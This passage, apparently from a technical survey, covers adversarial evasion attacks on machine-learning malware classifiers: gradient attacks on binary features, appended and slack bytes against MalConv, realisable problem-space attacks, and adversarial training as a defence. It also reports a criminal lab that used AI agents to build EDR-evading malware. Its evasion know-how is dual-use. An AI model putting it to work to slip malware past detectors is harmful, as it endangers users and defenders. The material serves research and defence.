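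**Bit coordinate ascent (BCA)** flips only one feature per step, the one with the largest value of (1 − 2xⱼᵗ) · ∂L/∂xⱼᵗ, so it can add at most 50 features in 50 steps. BGA and BCA each return the highest-loss vector they visited.

BGA fails on the four-feature classifier. The gradient at the starting point is (−0.152, −0.114, 0.114, 0.152), so the threshold for flipping a feature is 0.134. The fourth feature's gradient exceeds this threshold, but the third's does not. After the first step the sample is (1, 1, 0, 1), with a score of 0.5. The gradient is now larger, but the threshold has grown in proportion, so the third feature is never flipped and the classifier still detects the sample.

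BCA does better in the version that Li and colleagues describe, which considers only changes from 0 to 1. It adds the fourth feature, then the third, and evades this classifier in two steps. The published formula also compares features the malware already has, and here the first feature ties with the fourth. If the attack picks the first, it removes that feature, restores it, and returns to the same tie.

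### Results on undefended networks

These weaknesses may help explain why the attacks perform so unevenly. Podschwadt and Takabi (2019), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, tested all four on two Android datasets, Drebin (reduced to 500 features) and APDS (398 apps and 330 permission features). The table gives evasion rates against undefended networks, alongside those from the original Windows experiment. The last row shows the attack of Grosse and colleagues, which adds one absent feature at a time.

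| Attack | Windows API calls (Al-Dujaili and colleagues) | Drebin, 500 features (Podschwadt and Takabi) | APDS (Podschwadt and Takabi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1% | 5.6% | 11.7% |
| dFGSM | 99.7% | 15.0% | 100% |
| rFGSM | 99.7% | 15.0% | 100% |
| BGA | 99.7% | 5.6% | 11.7% |
| BCA | 41.7% | 12.7% | 13.7% |
| Grosse and colleagues | 99.7% | 32.8% | 100% |

BGA evaded detection almost every time on the Windows data but did not improve evasion on the two Android datasets. A threshold that most useful features do not meet, as in the four-feature example, would produce the kind of failure seen on Android, though Podschwadt and Takabi did not investigate the cause.

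The gap between the last two rows is odd because the two attacks should pick nearly the same features. BCA ranks features by how much they raise the loss, and the attack of Grosse and colleagues ranks them by how much they raise the predicted probability that the file is benign. In a network with two outputs that sum to 1, the derivative of the loss is the derivative of the benign probability divided by the malware probability. The divisor is the same for every feature, so both attacks rank the features in the same order. In the white-box tests of Li and colleagues, the accuracies left by the two attacks differed by less than 0.4 percentage points on each of six networks, five of which had some defence. In their grey-box tests, which used examples made on a substitute network, the two could differ widely. One hardened network kept an accuracy of 11.75% under the attack of Grosse and colleagues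 and 49.50% under BCA. The gaps in the table, which come from white-box attacks, may be due to implementation details, such as steps wasted on features that the attack is not allowed to remove. A low evasion rate for BCA alone is weak evidence that a classifier is robust.

The reduced Drebin network was the hardest to evade. Podschwadt and Takabi suggest that selecting 500 features left the attacks with fewer features to change. But Grosse and colleagues had found that reducing the number of features gave no protection in their tests and sometimes made evasion easier.

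Verwer and colleagues report on greedy random accelerated multi-bit search (GRAMS), a method that lies between BGA and BCA. It flips the features with the largest useful gradients, starting with eight at a time. If the loss rises, it doubles the number for the next step, and otherwise it tries smaller groups. The attack uses the gradient only to choose which changes to try, and checks each result on whole values. GRAMS came first in the attack track of the competition and tied for first in the defence track. Only nine teams competed, and the method's inventors co-wrote the report with the organisers.

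### Allowing removals

Some attacks are not limited to adding features. *Attack and Defense of Dynamic Analysis-Based, Adversarial Neural Malware Classification Models* (2017) proposed disabling features that point to malware, enabling features that point to benign software, or alternating between the two. Podschwadt and Takabi accept that an attacker may be able to achieve the same malicious behaviour another way, but expect this to take far more effort than adding features.

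Li and colleagues adapted PGD to allow both kinds of change. Their attack keeps a running perturbation δ and updates it like this:

δᵗ⁺¹ = clip( δᵗ + α · d )

The attack clips the change to each feature according to what the attacker may do to it. The change can range from 0 to 1 for an absent feature that the attacker can add, and from −1 to 0 for a present feature that the attacker can remove. All other features stay fixed. These limits apply at every step, so the search never moves towards a removal that the attacker would have to reverse. After the last step, the attack rounds each feature to the nearest value allowed for it.

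The four variants differ in the direction *d*:

- PGD-ℓ1 moves only the feature with the largest gradient entry, up or down. When removals are off the table, it reduces to BCA.
- PGD-ℓ2 and PGD-ℓ∞ take the same kinds of step as under the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits described earlier.
- PGD-Adam uses Adam, an optimiser that developers normally use to train networks. It adjusts the step for each feature separately, and the resulting moves are close to those of PGD-ℓ∞.

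If the attacker can remove both original features in the four-feature example, PGD-ℓ∞ with a total movement of 1 reaches (0, 0, 1, 1), which scores −4.5, compared with −1 for the best add-only version. The gain is smaller with only two changes, since removing the first feature and adding the fourth gives a score of −1.5.

Removing features made little difference on undefended networks, because adding them was enough. Li and colleagues attacked an undefended network with 800 malware samples from Drebin. Its accuracy fell to 0% under BGA, BCA and the attack of Grosse and colleagues, none of which removes features. PGD-ℓ1 and PGD-ℓ∞ also reduced it to 0%, while PGD-Adam left it at 1.13% and PGD-ℓ2 at 3%.

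On the 500-feature Drebin network, Podschwadt and Takabi measured an evasion rate of 32.8% for adding features, 25.4% for removing them and 27.0% for alternating between the two. The alternating attack's lower rate than additions alone reflects a poor search, since an attacker who can do both could always choose only to add. Adding features at random achieved 6.0%, barely above the 5.6% that the network missed without any attack.

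### The dispute over rounding

Podschwadt and Takabi concluded that the choice of rounding scheme matters little, since dFGSM and rFGSM had the same evasion rate on both datasets, but Jafari and Shameli-Sendi found that it matters a great deal. They attacked a network trained on 10,000 Drebin features, using 3,104 malicious apps, and compared the deterministic and randomised schemes with their own, prioritised rounding. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on 100% of samples with prioritised rounding and 49.45% with the next-best scheme.

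Prioritised rounding starts from the original sample and applies the attack's proposed changes one at a time, from largest to smallest, setting each feature to 0 or 1. It runs the classifier after each change and stops as soon as the sample is classified as benign. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi also built the scheme into a new attack, σ-binary, which evades many hardened models too.

The four-feature classifier shows why Carlini and Wagner's attack depends so heavily on this step. Their attack looks for the smallest change in ℓ2 length, which it found at (0.6, 0.7, 0.3, 0.4), right on the boundary between malware and benign. The three schemes treat that vector very differently, if removals are allowed:

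- Deterministic rounding returns the original sample, (1, 1, 0, 0), and the attack fails.
- Randomised rounding produces an evading vector about 44% of the time.
- Prioritised rounding begins with the first and fourth features, whose changes of 0.4 are the largest. Removing the first lowers the score to 0.5, adding the fourth lowers it to −1.5, and the attack succeeds with two changes.

Rounding matters much less for FGSM and PGD. With 50 steps of 0.02, any feature whose gradient keeps its sign ends at exactly 0 or 1, where both older schemes give the same result. This fits Podschwadt and Takabi's results on the reduced Drebin data, where dFGSM and rFGSM also changed the same number of features, 7.16 on average. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi similarly explain that PGD-ℓ2 and PGD-ℓ∞ remain more effective after rounding because they push samples well past the boundary.

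The two findings are compatible because they concern different attacks and different rounding schemes. Podschwadt and Takabi compared two simple schemes on an attack that produces nearly whole values. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tested prioritised rounding on Carlini and Wagner's attack, which produces many small fractions, and on σ-zero, which tries to change as few features as possible. The gain was much smaller for σ-zero, from 94.88% to 100%. Part of the advantage also comes from what amounts to a second search, because prioritised rounding tests the sample after every change, while the older schemes convert the vector without consulting the classifier.

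Rounding may lower the evasion rate even when two schemes evade equally often. On the reduced Drebin data, both versions of FGSM reached 15.0%, while adding one feature at a time reached 32.8% under the same add-only rule. Both versions therefore missed samples that would have evaded detection, whether because of the rounding or because the relaxed gradients were misleading.

The two simple schemes can also give different evasion rates when the network has been trained against one of them. Al-Dujaili and colleagues trained a network on dFGSM examples, and its evasion rate was 6.4% under dFGSM but 21.1% under rFGSM. A developer who tested that network only with deterministic rounding would have underestimated the evasion rate more than threefold.

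## From a perturbed input to a file that still runs

Rounding every feature to 0 or 1 gives a valid feature vector, but the attacker also needs a working program. A classifier that reads raw bytes takes the file itself as input, but the attacker still has to turn each perturbed vector back into a real byte, and can change only bytes that the program does not need.

### Gradients through a table of bytes

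Byte values are discrete, so the attacker can't compute a gradient for them directly and has to compute it for the eight-number vectors that represent them in MalConv's embedding table. The gradient shows which way to move a vector, but the table has only 256 vectors, and the resulting vector is almost never one of them.

Kreuk, Barak and colleagues (2018), in *Deceiving End-to-End Deep Learning Malware Detectors using Adversarial Examples*, applied FGSM repeatedly to the vectors and then replaced each result with the nearest vector in the table. *Adversarial Malware Binaries* uses a rule based on direction. Let **z** be a byte's current vector, **g** the gradient of the malware probability with respect to **z**, and **m**ᵢ the table's vector for byte value *i*. The rule is:

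n = −g / ‖g‖

sᵢ = n · (mᵢ − z)

dᵢ = ‖mᵢ − (z + sᵢn)‖

choose the *i* with the smallest dᵢ among those with sᵢ > 0

Here *n* is the direction in which the malware probability falls fastest, sᵢ is how far byte *i* lies along *n*, and dᵢ is its perpendicular distance from the line along *n*.

In a simplified table with two numbers per byte, suppose the current vector is (0, 0) and the probability falls fastest in the direction (1, 0). The table offers three other bytes:

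| Byte | Vector | s | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0.5) | 2 | 0.5 |
| B | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | (−1, 0.1) | −1 | 0.1 |

The rule excludes C, which lies in the wrong direction, and chooses A. With the nearest-vector method, the result depends on the step size. A step of 0.6 reaches (0.6, 0), where the closest vector is still the original one, so the byte does not change. With a step of 1.2, the method chooses A.

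The directional rule also has a weakness, because it ranks the bytes by dᵢ alone. On the straight-line approximation, the expected drop in the malware probability is proportional to sᵢ. A fourth byte at (0.1, 0.05) would rank above A even though its expected effect is only a twentieth as large.

Later attacks rely less on the approximation. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which selects positions and new values using the gradient, then runs the model on several candidates and keeps the best. Testing more candidates at each step helped, but the gains soon levelled off because the gradient already showed which positions were important.

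### The first attacks on raw bytes

Three studies from 2018 attacked MalConv by adding or changing only bytes that do not affect how a program runs. The new bytes went at the end of the file, and the changed ones were in slack, the unused gaps between its sections. The results are now mainly of historical interest because the MalConv network was published in 2017.

*Adversarial Malware Binaries* trained the network on half of 13,195 Windows files and attacked 200 malware samples from the other half. Appending 10,000 bytes chosen by the directional rule raised the evasion rate to 60%, while random bytes had little effect. The paper describes the change as less than 1% of the network's input, but that input was a million bytes long, including padding. Adding 10,000 bytes to the 33,334-byte program in the EMBER example would increase its size by 30%.

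Kreuk and colleagues reported an evasion rate of about 99% with far fewer bytes. They added just enough to complete the file's last 500-byte window and fill one more, which took between 500 and 999 bytes. The 33,334-byte program would grow by 666 bytes, or 2%. Adding up to 2,500 bytes worked no better.

However, the network's training data may have made evasion easier. The 10,866 malicious training files lacked headers (the blocks at the start of a program that describe its contents), while the malware used in the attack had them. If the 7,150 benign training files also had headers, the network may have learned to treat a header as a sign of benign software.

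Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, checked whether such results held for networks with more training data. They attacked three versions of MalConv with a single FGSM step on appended bytes, using 400 malware samples that the network had detected beforehand. The table gives attack success rates:

| Bytes appended | Trained on 8,598 files | Trained on EMBER | Trained on 12.5 million files |
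|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 13% | 13% |
| 2,000 | 2% | 18% | 30% |
| 5,000 | 2% | 26% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 33% | 71% |

The network with the most training data was the easiest to evade. Suciu and colleagues suggest that it had learned more about byte sequences, which made a single gradient more informative. FGSM hardly worked against the smallest network, which had overfitted to peculiarities of its training files and was only 73% accurate on unaltered files, compared with 89% for the largest. Testing only the smallest network would therefore have understated how effective the attack was.

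Suciu and colleagues also tried to reproduce the attack from *Adversarial Malware Binaries*, but none of their samples evaded detection. Some bytes kept cycling through the same values, much as PGD alternated between 0.3 and 0.4 in the one-feature example. The two versions of MalConv also differed in how they padded short files. Suciu and colleagues used a special symbol, while the earlier study used the byte value 0.

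A second disagreement, over random appended bytes, may come only from how the studies counted successes. Suciu and colleagues found that random bytes never evaded detection, and they contrast this with success rates of up to 15% in the earlier study. But the earlier network detected only 84.68% of malware on average, so it missed about 15% without any attack. If the 200 attacked samples included malware that the network already missed, the random bytes may have contributed nothing.

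### Why position and file length mattered

MalConv keeps only the strongest response from each of its 128 filters and discards where in the file it occurred. At most 128 of a file's windows, which can number more than 4,000, therefore influence the verdict. Added bytes that trigger stronger responses replace the malware's own. Kreuk and colleagues moved their added bytes from the end of a file to the middle, and every sample still evaded detection. 75% of samples also evaded detection when they inserted bytes made for a different file.

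Position still matters indirectly, because the most informative bytes tend to come early and bytes at the end have to outweigh them. In a sample of 200 malicious files, Suciu and colleagues found that the first half megabyte supplied 79% of the features the network used, although 45% of the files were longer than that.

Slack bytes have the advantage of sharing a window with existing content. Against the network trained on 12.5 million files, changing about 1,000 slack bytes per file succeeded 27% of the time, compared with about 20% for the same number of appended bytes. But the files had only about 2,000 slack bytes on average, and the success rate never rose above 28%. *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020) retested several attacks on a range of networks and also found too little slack for a significant effect. Attacks that rewrote more of the header substantially lowered detection on some of the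 networks.

*Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2019) traced MalConv's verdicts to individual bytes and found that the network gave weight to parts of Windows files known to carry no useful information. This may help explain why so few bytes can change the verdict.

File length also limits the attack, because appended bytes have no effect if the network never reads them. In Suciu and colleagues' sample, 13% of the malware exceeded MalConv's limit of about two million bytes. MalConv's successor, MalConv2, reads up to 16 MB, according to *Intra-Section Code Cave Injection for Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (2024). With a higher limit, the network reads more of the malicious code, but it also reads bytes appended to larger files. *Bytes to Threats* still lists extreme input length as a major challenge for detectors of this kind.

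### Four conditions for a realisable attack

An attacker can give appended bytes any value without changing the rest of the program, but most changes to software have wider effects. Pierazzi and colleagues set out four conditions that an altered file T(z) must meet, where *z* is the original file.

1. Available transformations: the attacker must be able to make the change automatically with the operations at hand, such as adding code but not removing it.
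2. Preserved semantics: T(z) must still do what *z* did. No procedure can decide this for every pair of programs, so the definition relies on a chosen set of tests, and both files must give the same result on each.
3. Plausibility: a person who inspects T(z) must find it believable as an ordinary file of its kind. This usually requires human judgement.
4. Robustness to preprocessing: the attack must survive whatever automatic clean-up comes before the classifier. Formally, A(T(z)) = T(z) for every expected preprocessing step A, which means that the step leaves the altered file unchanged.

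Whether an attack is realisable depends on which tests, inspectors and preprocessing steps it has to pass, so a study needs to state these to fully define its attacker.

The 2018 attacks met the second condition by design because they changed only bytes that the program did not use. Kreuk and colleagues compared records of what the programs did before and after the change and found them identical. Average entropy rose from 3.75 to 4.1, well below the value of 6 that suggests compressed or encrypted code.

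### Why a feature vector cannot simply be turned back into a file

Suppose a gradient attack on an Android classifier proposes adding one API call. The call needs valid arguments, and the app may also need a new class or library to support it. These additions can switch on other features, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. If *x* is the original vector, δ the change the attacker wants and η (eta) the side effects, the altered file has the vector:

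φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

In the four-feature classifier, adding both absent features gave (1, 1, 1, 1), which scored −1 and evaded detection. Suppose the classifier also has a fifth feature with a weight of 1.2, and the code that supplies the fourth feature always adds the fifth. The score becomes 0.2 and the classifier detects the file. If the fifth weight were −1.2, the side effect would help the attacker, but the gradient gives the attacker no control over which of these happens.

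The attacker generally cannot calculate η in advance, because the same addition can have different side effects in different programs. A sample that has only just crossed the boundary, such as one from Carlini and Wagner's attack, is therefore a risky target to build. A sample further inside the benign region can still be classified as benign despite some harmful side effects.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a realisable attack can exist only if some allowed change to the feature vector evades the classifier. They also prove that such a change is enough if, for every allowed change to the vector, the attacker knows a valid change to the file that produces exactly that vector. Appended bytes satisfy this condition if nothing inspects or removes them. Drebin's features generally do not, because of the side effects. Proof that no attack on feature vectors exists therefore rules out a realisable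 attack, but a successful attack on feature vectors doesn't prove that a realisable one exists unless the condition holds.

However, side effects do not necessarily protect a classifier. Pierazzi and colleagues copied pieces of code from benign apps into Android malware, in places where the code would never run. They estimated the features of each piece, including side effects, before choosing which to use. They attacked Drebin's linear model and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features.

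Before the attack, the ordinary model detected 5,330 of 5,952 malicious apps and the hardened model, Sec-SVM, detected 4,108. The attack succeeded on every detected app that the software modified without an error, and modifying an app usually took less than 100 seconds. Sec-SVM forced the attack to add more features, but larger changes to the vector did not necessarily mean larger changes to the app, so the number of altered features had overstated how much protection Sec-SVM gave.

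### Three hard cases

In the first case, the altered image does not correspond to a working program. Suppose an attacker uses FGSM against a classifier that turns each byte into one pixel, with a budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255. Unless the gradient there is zero, the first pixel of a Windows program changes from 77 to 69 or 85, and the second from 90 to 82 or 98. The file no longer begins with the bytes MZ, so Windows will not run it.

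The attacker can convert these pixels back into bytes, but the result is not a working program, so it fails the second condition. If the classifier shrinks its images to a standard size, each pixel blends several bytes, which makes the original bytes hard to recover. An attack limited to pixels that represent unused bytes could still produce a working program.

In the second case, a preprocessor strips out the bytes added to the file. The file runs and behaves as before, so it meets the first two conditions. But Pierazzi and colleagues note that the bytes appended in *Adversarial Malware Binaries* would not survive a step that removes redundant bytes. The classifier would then receive the original program and detect it again. Whether a file is realisable can therefore depend on the product it is meant to evade.

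The formal condition is stricter than evasion requires, because it rules out any change by the preprocessor. An attack would violate the condition if preprocessing removed half the added bytes, even if the other half still fooled the classifier.

An added Android permission is harder to judge. Grosse and colleagues added manifest entries without changing the malware's behaviour. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that a preprocessor can detect and remove permissions the app never uses. The attacker could add code that uses the permission, but that would introduce side-effect features. A long list of permissions may also look suspicious to an analyst. In their own attack, Pierazzi and colleagues let each borrowed piece of code add at most one permission, and none that Android classes as dangerous.

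### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Even a realisable gradient attack may not resemble what criminals do. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, argues that attackers use simple tactics against systems that rely on machine learning. Its co-authors include people from Meta and Norton, and Pierazzi, who had led the work on problem-space attacks. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify any attacker who had computed gradients to craft a real attack. Their evidence extends beyond malware and includes an analysis of entries to a 2021 anti-phishing competition.

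*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) supports their view. It reviews supposedly real cases, mainly from a catalogue kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. In some, the attack would not have achieved a real attacker's goals. In others, academics had carried out the attack without malicious intent, sometimes against production systems.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly argues that outsiders cannot see the gradients of network intrusion detection models or easily query them, and that simple changes that need no knowledge of the model are more practical. The argument applies less well to antivirus software, because an attacker can install a product and test files against it.

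The lack of known cases is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a security company that finds an evading file may learn nothing about how the attacker made it.

The main reply is that gradient attacks measure the worst case. Pierazzi and colleagues assume an attacker with full knowledge, following Kerckhoffs' principle, the cryptographic rule that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* adds that an attacker could run much the same search without gradients, by testing random changes and keeping the best. On this view, gradients mainly save the attacker time, so a classifier that is weak against gradient attacks may also be weak against an attacker who has no gradients but more time.

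Attackers may benefit less from a substitute model, however. Suciu and colleagues took samples that evaded one version of MalConv and tried them on a version trained on different data, and at most two out of 400 evaded it. The researchers tested only single-step attacks, so a stronger attack might transfer better.

In a case from June 2026, an attacker refined malware by trial and error. Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* describes a testing lab that the security company Sophos linked to ransomware and data theft. Its operators used AI agents to build malware variants and test them against products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. They tested more than 70 evasion techniques, some apparently taken from published security research. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Uses AI to Build EDR Evasion Tools* adds that people reviewed each round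 of building and testing.

Testing variants in this way requires access to the products but not to their gradients, which fits the argument of Apruzzese and colleagues. It also shows that some attackers are willing to search systematically, an assumption of the worst-case argument. It is unclear how well the search worked. The lab claimed rising success rates in its documentation, but according to Help Net Security, the test data Sophos reviewed did not support the claim. Sophos thought hallucinations by the language models were probably part of the reason.

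One lab also does not show how common the practice is. Sophos reviewed its casework for the 12 months to June 2026 and confirmed 34 cases of attackers using AI. It added four found through other investigations, one of which involved AI-assisted evasion of detection. These figures count attackers who use AI as a tool, so they do not show how many tune their malware against a classifier.

The lab also shows a limit of the worst-case argument. A gradient attack can at best find the most damaging change within its perturbation set, such as 10,000 appended bytes. The lab's variants used encryption and alternative ways of running code, which can alter far more of a file than that. They were tested against endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools, which also monitor what programs do once they run. A static classifier could resist every change in a gradient test's perturbation set and still miss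 malware rebuilt with encryption or a different way of running code.

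## How adversarial training works

Adversarial training runs evasion attacks against the classifier as it learns. The attacks start again after every update, because new parameters can change which version of a malware sample is hardest to detect.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss on the training samples. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each sample with the highest loss among its allowed versions:

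min over θ of E [ max over x̄ in S(x) of L(θ, x̄, y) ]

Here S(x) is the perturbation set of the sample *x*, and E is the average over all samples and their labels *y*. The objective is to find the parameters that minimise the average loss on each sample's worst allowed version. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation fits the model to the samples that the attack produces.

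In the four-feature classifier, the malware sample (1, 1, 0, 0) has four allowed versions. The original has a loss of 0.08, the two versions with one feature added have losses of 0.31 and 0.47, and the version with both added has a loss of 1.31. Ordinary training uses the original's loss and changes the model very little, since the classifier already detects the original. Adversarial training uses the highest loss, 1.31, so it changes the model more.

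A malware sample evades this classifier only if its loss is above 0.69, the negative logarithm of 0.5. If the highest loss in the perturbation set S(x) is below that value, no allowed version of the sample can evade detection. Mądry and colleagues wanted this kind of guarantee against every attack within the set. But the highest loss an attack finds may be lower than the true maximum.

### One minibatch of SLEIPNIR

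Al-Dujaili and colleagues adapted this min-max objective, also called a saddle-point problem, to yes-or-no malware features in an algorithm called SLEIPNIR. They trained a neural network with three hidden layers of 300 neurons each, updating its parameters after each minibatch of 16 files.

For a minibatch with eight malicious and eight benign files, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Read the 16 feature vectors and their labels.
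2. Attack each of the eight malicious vectors, using the network's current parameters. The developer chooses one of the four attacks on binary features (dFGSM, rFGSM, BGA or BCA), which runs for 50 steps and returns one version of each file.
3. Replace the eight malicious vectors with these versions, still labelled malware, and leave the benign vectors unchanged.
4. Compute the average loss over the 16 vectors and update the parameters once.

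The algorithm then moves on to the next minibatch and attacks the updated network. An unaltered malware vector stays in the minibatch only if the attack finds no version with a higher loss. The training set had 22,800 files, half of them malicious, and training made 150 passes through it, which involved about 1.7 million attacks. Al-Dujaili and colleagues kept the parameters that gave the lowest loss on a separate validation set.

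For *s* files, *r* of them malicious, the objective for one minibatch is:

min over θ of (1/s) · [ Σ max L(θ, x̄, 1) + Σ L(θ, x, 0) ]

The first sum runs over the *r* malware samples and takes the maximum over S(x) for each, and the second runs over the *s* − *r* benign samples.

Adversarial training does not alter benign files, because their developers have no reason to want an antivirus product to flag them. Al-Dujaili and colleagues mention one exception, an attacker who plants altered benign files to corrupt the training data, but leave it for future work.

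Perturbing both classes would also make the objective impossible to satisfy under the add-only rule. Adding features can turn any file's vector into the one in which every feature is present, so the classifier would have to label that vector both malware and benign.

Al-Dujaili and colleagues also counted the distinct malware vectors used to train the network. Training with randomised rounding used about four times as many as ordinary training, partly because the same sample can round differently each time. They propose tracking this count during training as an indicator of robustness, but acknowledge that it ignores where the new vectors lie in relation to benign files.

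### One training step by hand

The four-feature classifier has weights (2, 1.5, −1.5, −2) and a bias of −1. It gives the evading version (1, 1, 1, 1) a score of −1 and a malware probability *p* of 0.269.

To lower the loss on this sample, training adds the learning rate times (1 − p) to the weight of every feature present, and the same amount to the bias. With a learning rate of 1, each of the five numbers rises by 0.731. The weights become (2.731, 2.231, −0.769, −1.269) and the bias −0.269. The evading sample now scores:

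2.731 + 2.231 − 0.769 − 1.269 − 0.269 = 2.655

After this one training step, the model confidently detects the evading version it had missed. The last two features still count as evidence of benign software, but less strongly. Training on the original sample (1, 1, 0, 0) instead would have raised the evading version's score only to −0.772, because the model already gave the original a 92.4% probability of being malware, so its weights would have changed little.

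The same step also turns a benign file with the vector (1, 0, 0, 1) into a false alarm. The classifier had labelled the file correctly, with a score of −1. Three of the five numbers that rose contribute to its score, which is now 1.193.

Benign samples in the minibatch pull some of this back. If the minibatch contains both the adversarial version and this benign file, training lowers the weights of the features in the benign file while raising those in the malware. SLEIPNIR averages the loss over the minibatch, so each of the two files contributes half of its usual update:

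| File | Label | Score before | After training on (1, 1, 1, 1) alone | After training on both files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | malware | 2.5 | 4.693 | 3.328 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | malware | −1 | 2.655 | 0.424 |
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | benign | −1 | 1.193 | −0.307 |

With both files in the minibatch, the classifier labels all three vectors correctly, but with less margin. Half a step on the malware alone would have left the benign file at 0.097, which is still a false alarm. In a real dataset, thousands of malware samples and benign files drive competing updates to the same parameters, and the classifier may not end up labeling them all correctly.

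### What Danskin's theorem supplies

The hand calculation held the sample (1, 1, 1, 1) fixed while changing the weights. But the worst version depends on the weights, so it is not obvious that this lowers the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies the shortcut under certain conditions. If the loss varies smoothly with the parameters and a single version x* is the worst, then:

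∇θ max L(θ, x̄, y) = ∇θ L(θ, x*, y)

The left side is the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the parameters, and the right side is the ordinary training gradient for x*. They are equal because a small enough change in the parameters affects the worst-case loss in the same way as the loss on x*. The developer can therefore run the attack and train on its result as an ordinary sample, without accounting for how the attack found it.

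The theorem guarantees less when two versions tie for worst. Mądry and colleagues had inferred that training on either one would reduce the worst-case loss, but *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* gives a counterexample. To see how this can happen, suppose a model has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and two versions of a malware sample score 2a − b and 2b − a. When both parameters are 0, both versions score 0. Training on the first version raises *a* and lowers *b*, for instance to 0.2 and −0.1. The first version then scores 0.5, but the second falls to −0.4 and evades detection. Increasing both parameters to 0.1 would have raised both scores to 0.1.

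This conflict can't arise in a linear classifier with yes-or-no features. All versions of a malware sample share the bias and the sample's original features, so a training step that raises one version's score also raises the others. In a neural network, a step that raises the score of one version may not raise the rest.

The counterexample also led to a proposal to combine the gradients from several adversarial examples into one update. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes this method for text classifiers, whose inputs, like malware features, are discrete. In tests on photographs, some networks trained this way gained robustness faster early in training. But ordinary PGD training still did better on networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, two very common components, and *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* says that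 current theory cannot explain why.

A more common problem is that the attack may not find the worst version. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem does not strictly apply to an inexact solution, although adversarial training still seems to work well in practice against the kind of attack used in training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example in which a wrong solution yields a gradient of zero, so training cannot proceed. Weak attacks on a malware classifier can have nearly the same effect. If the attack returns a version that the model already detects with near certainty, the update is tiny, even though another version may evade detection.

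Mądry and colleagues argued that an imperfect attack is still useful because the adversarial example it finds is the worst within some smaller part of the perturbation set. Training on it makes progress against an attacker confined to that part. They disregarded the sharp bends that ReLUs create in the loss at some parameter values, because training almost never lands exactly on one. In their experiments, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

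Binary features are compatible with the theorem, which requires the loss to be smooth in the model's parameters but allows a finite perturbation set. However, S(x) is usually far too large to search in full, and 50 steps of BGA visit at most 51 vectors, including the original. The attack may be certain to have found the worst version only among those vectors. Al-Dujaili and colleagues justified using approximate solutions by citing experiments with continuous features, so the justification for binary features depends on how well the trained models resist attacks.

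### Retraining and random augmentation

In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues (2024) distinguish adversarial training from adversarial retraining. In retraining, which is simpler, the developer generates a batch of adversarial examples, adds it to the training data and trains the classifier again. The paper cites nine earlier malware studies that relied on retraining.

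The term "adversarial training" often covers both. Li, Zhang and Guo (2023), in *ATWM*, use it for a defence of a classifier that reads Windows files as images. The defence first trains a model on unaltered files. It then inserts or replaces bytes in those files, using random values or values based on the model's gradient, and looks for versions that the model misclassifies. Finally, it trains on these versions and the original files together. Because all the adversarial examples come from the first model, this is retraining in Bostani and colleagues' sense.

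Adversarial training repeats the attack as the model changes because attackers can adapt to the new model. Suppose a linear classifier has a bias of 0 and three features with weights 1, −2 and −1.9. A malware sample has only the first feature, and the attacker may add one more. Adding the second feature gives the lowest score, −1, so the developer trains on that version. After one step with a learning rate of 0.5, it scores 0.10 and the classifier detects it. But the version with the third feature now scores −0.17 and still evades detection. In adversarial training, the next attack would find this version and the next update would correct for it. A fixed batch of attacks generated against the first model would contain only the version with the second feature.

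In this case, more training on that one version would eventually fix both, because they share a feature and the bias. A developer cannot count on this when the training data also includes benign files, because training on them lowers the shared weights again.

Random data augmentation also trains on altered samples, but it chooses the changes without regard to the model, so it tends to produce samples that the classifier already handles. When Podschwadt and Takabi added features at random, for instance, the evasion rate barely changed. Such samples would give the model little to correct, while an attack is designed to find the samples with the highest loss.

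### What each attack costs in training

Every parameter update needs one gradient with respect to the parameters. FGSM adds one gradient with respect to the input, and PGD adds one for each step. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) therefore counts one pass through the data with FGSM training as equivalent to two passes of standard training.

Seven-step PGD needs eight gradients per sample and FGSM needs two, so training with PGD should take four times as long. On small colour photographs, one pass through the data took 105 seconds with PGD and 25 seconds with FGSM, a ratio of 4.1.

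In SLEIPNIR, a minibatch of eight malicious and eight benign files needs 51 gradients for each malicious file and one for each benign file, or 416 in total. That is 26 times as many as ordinary training needs. FGSM training would need only 24 for the same files, which would save a lot of computation if it protected the classifier equally well.

### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training can produce a network that resists FGSM but not stronger attacks. Mądry and colleagues trained a network for colour photographs on FGSM examples with a budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255. It was 95.1% accurate under FGSM, higher than its 90.3% on unaltered photographs, but 0.0% accurate under seven-step PGD. They attribute these results to the narrow range of examples that FGSM produces, which a network can learn to recognise. They considered FGSM a reasonable choice for small budgets.

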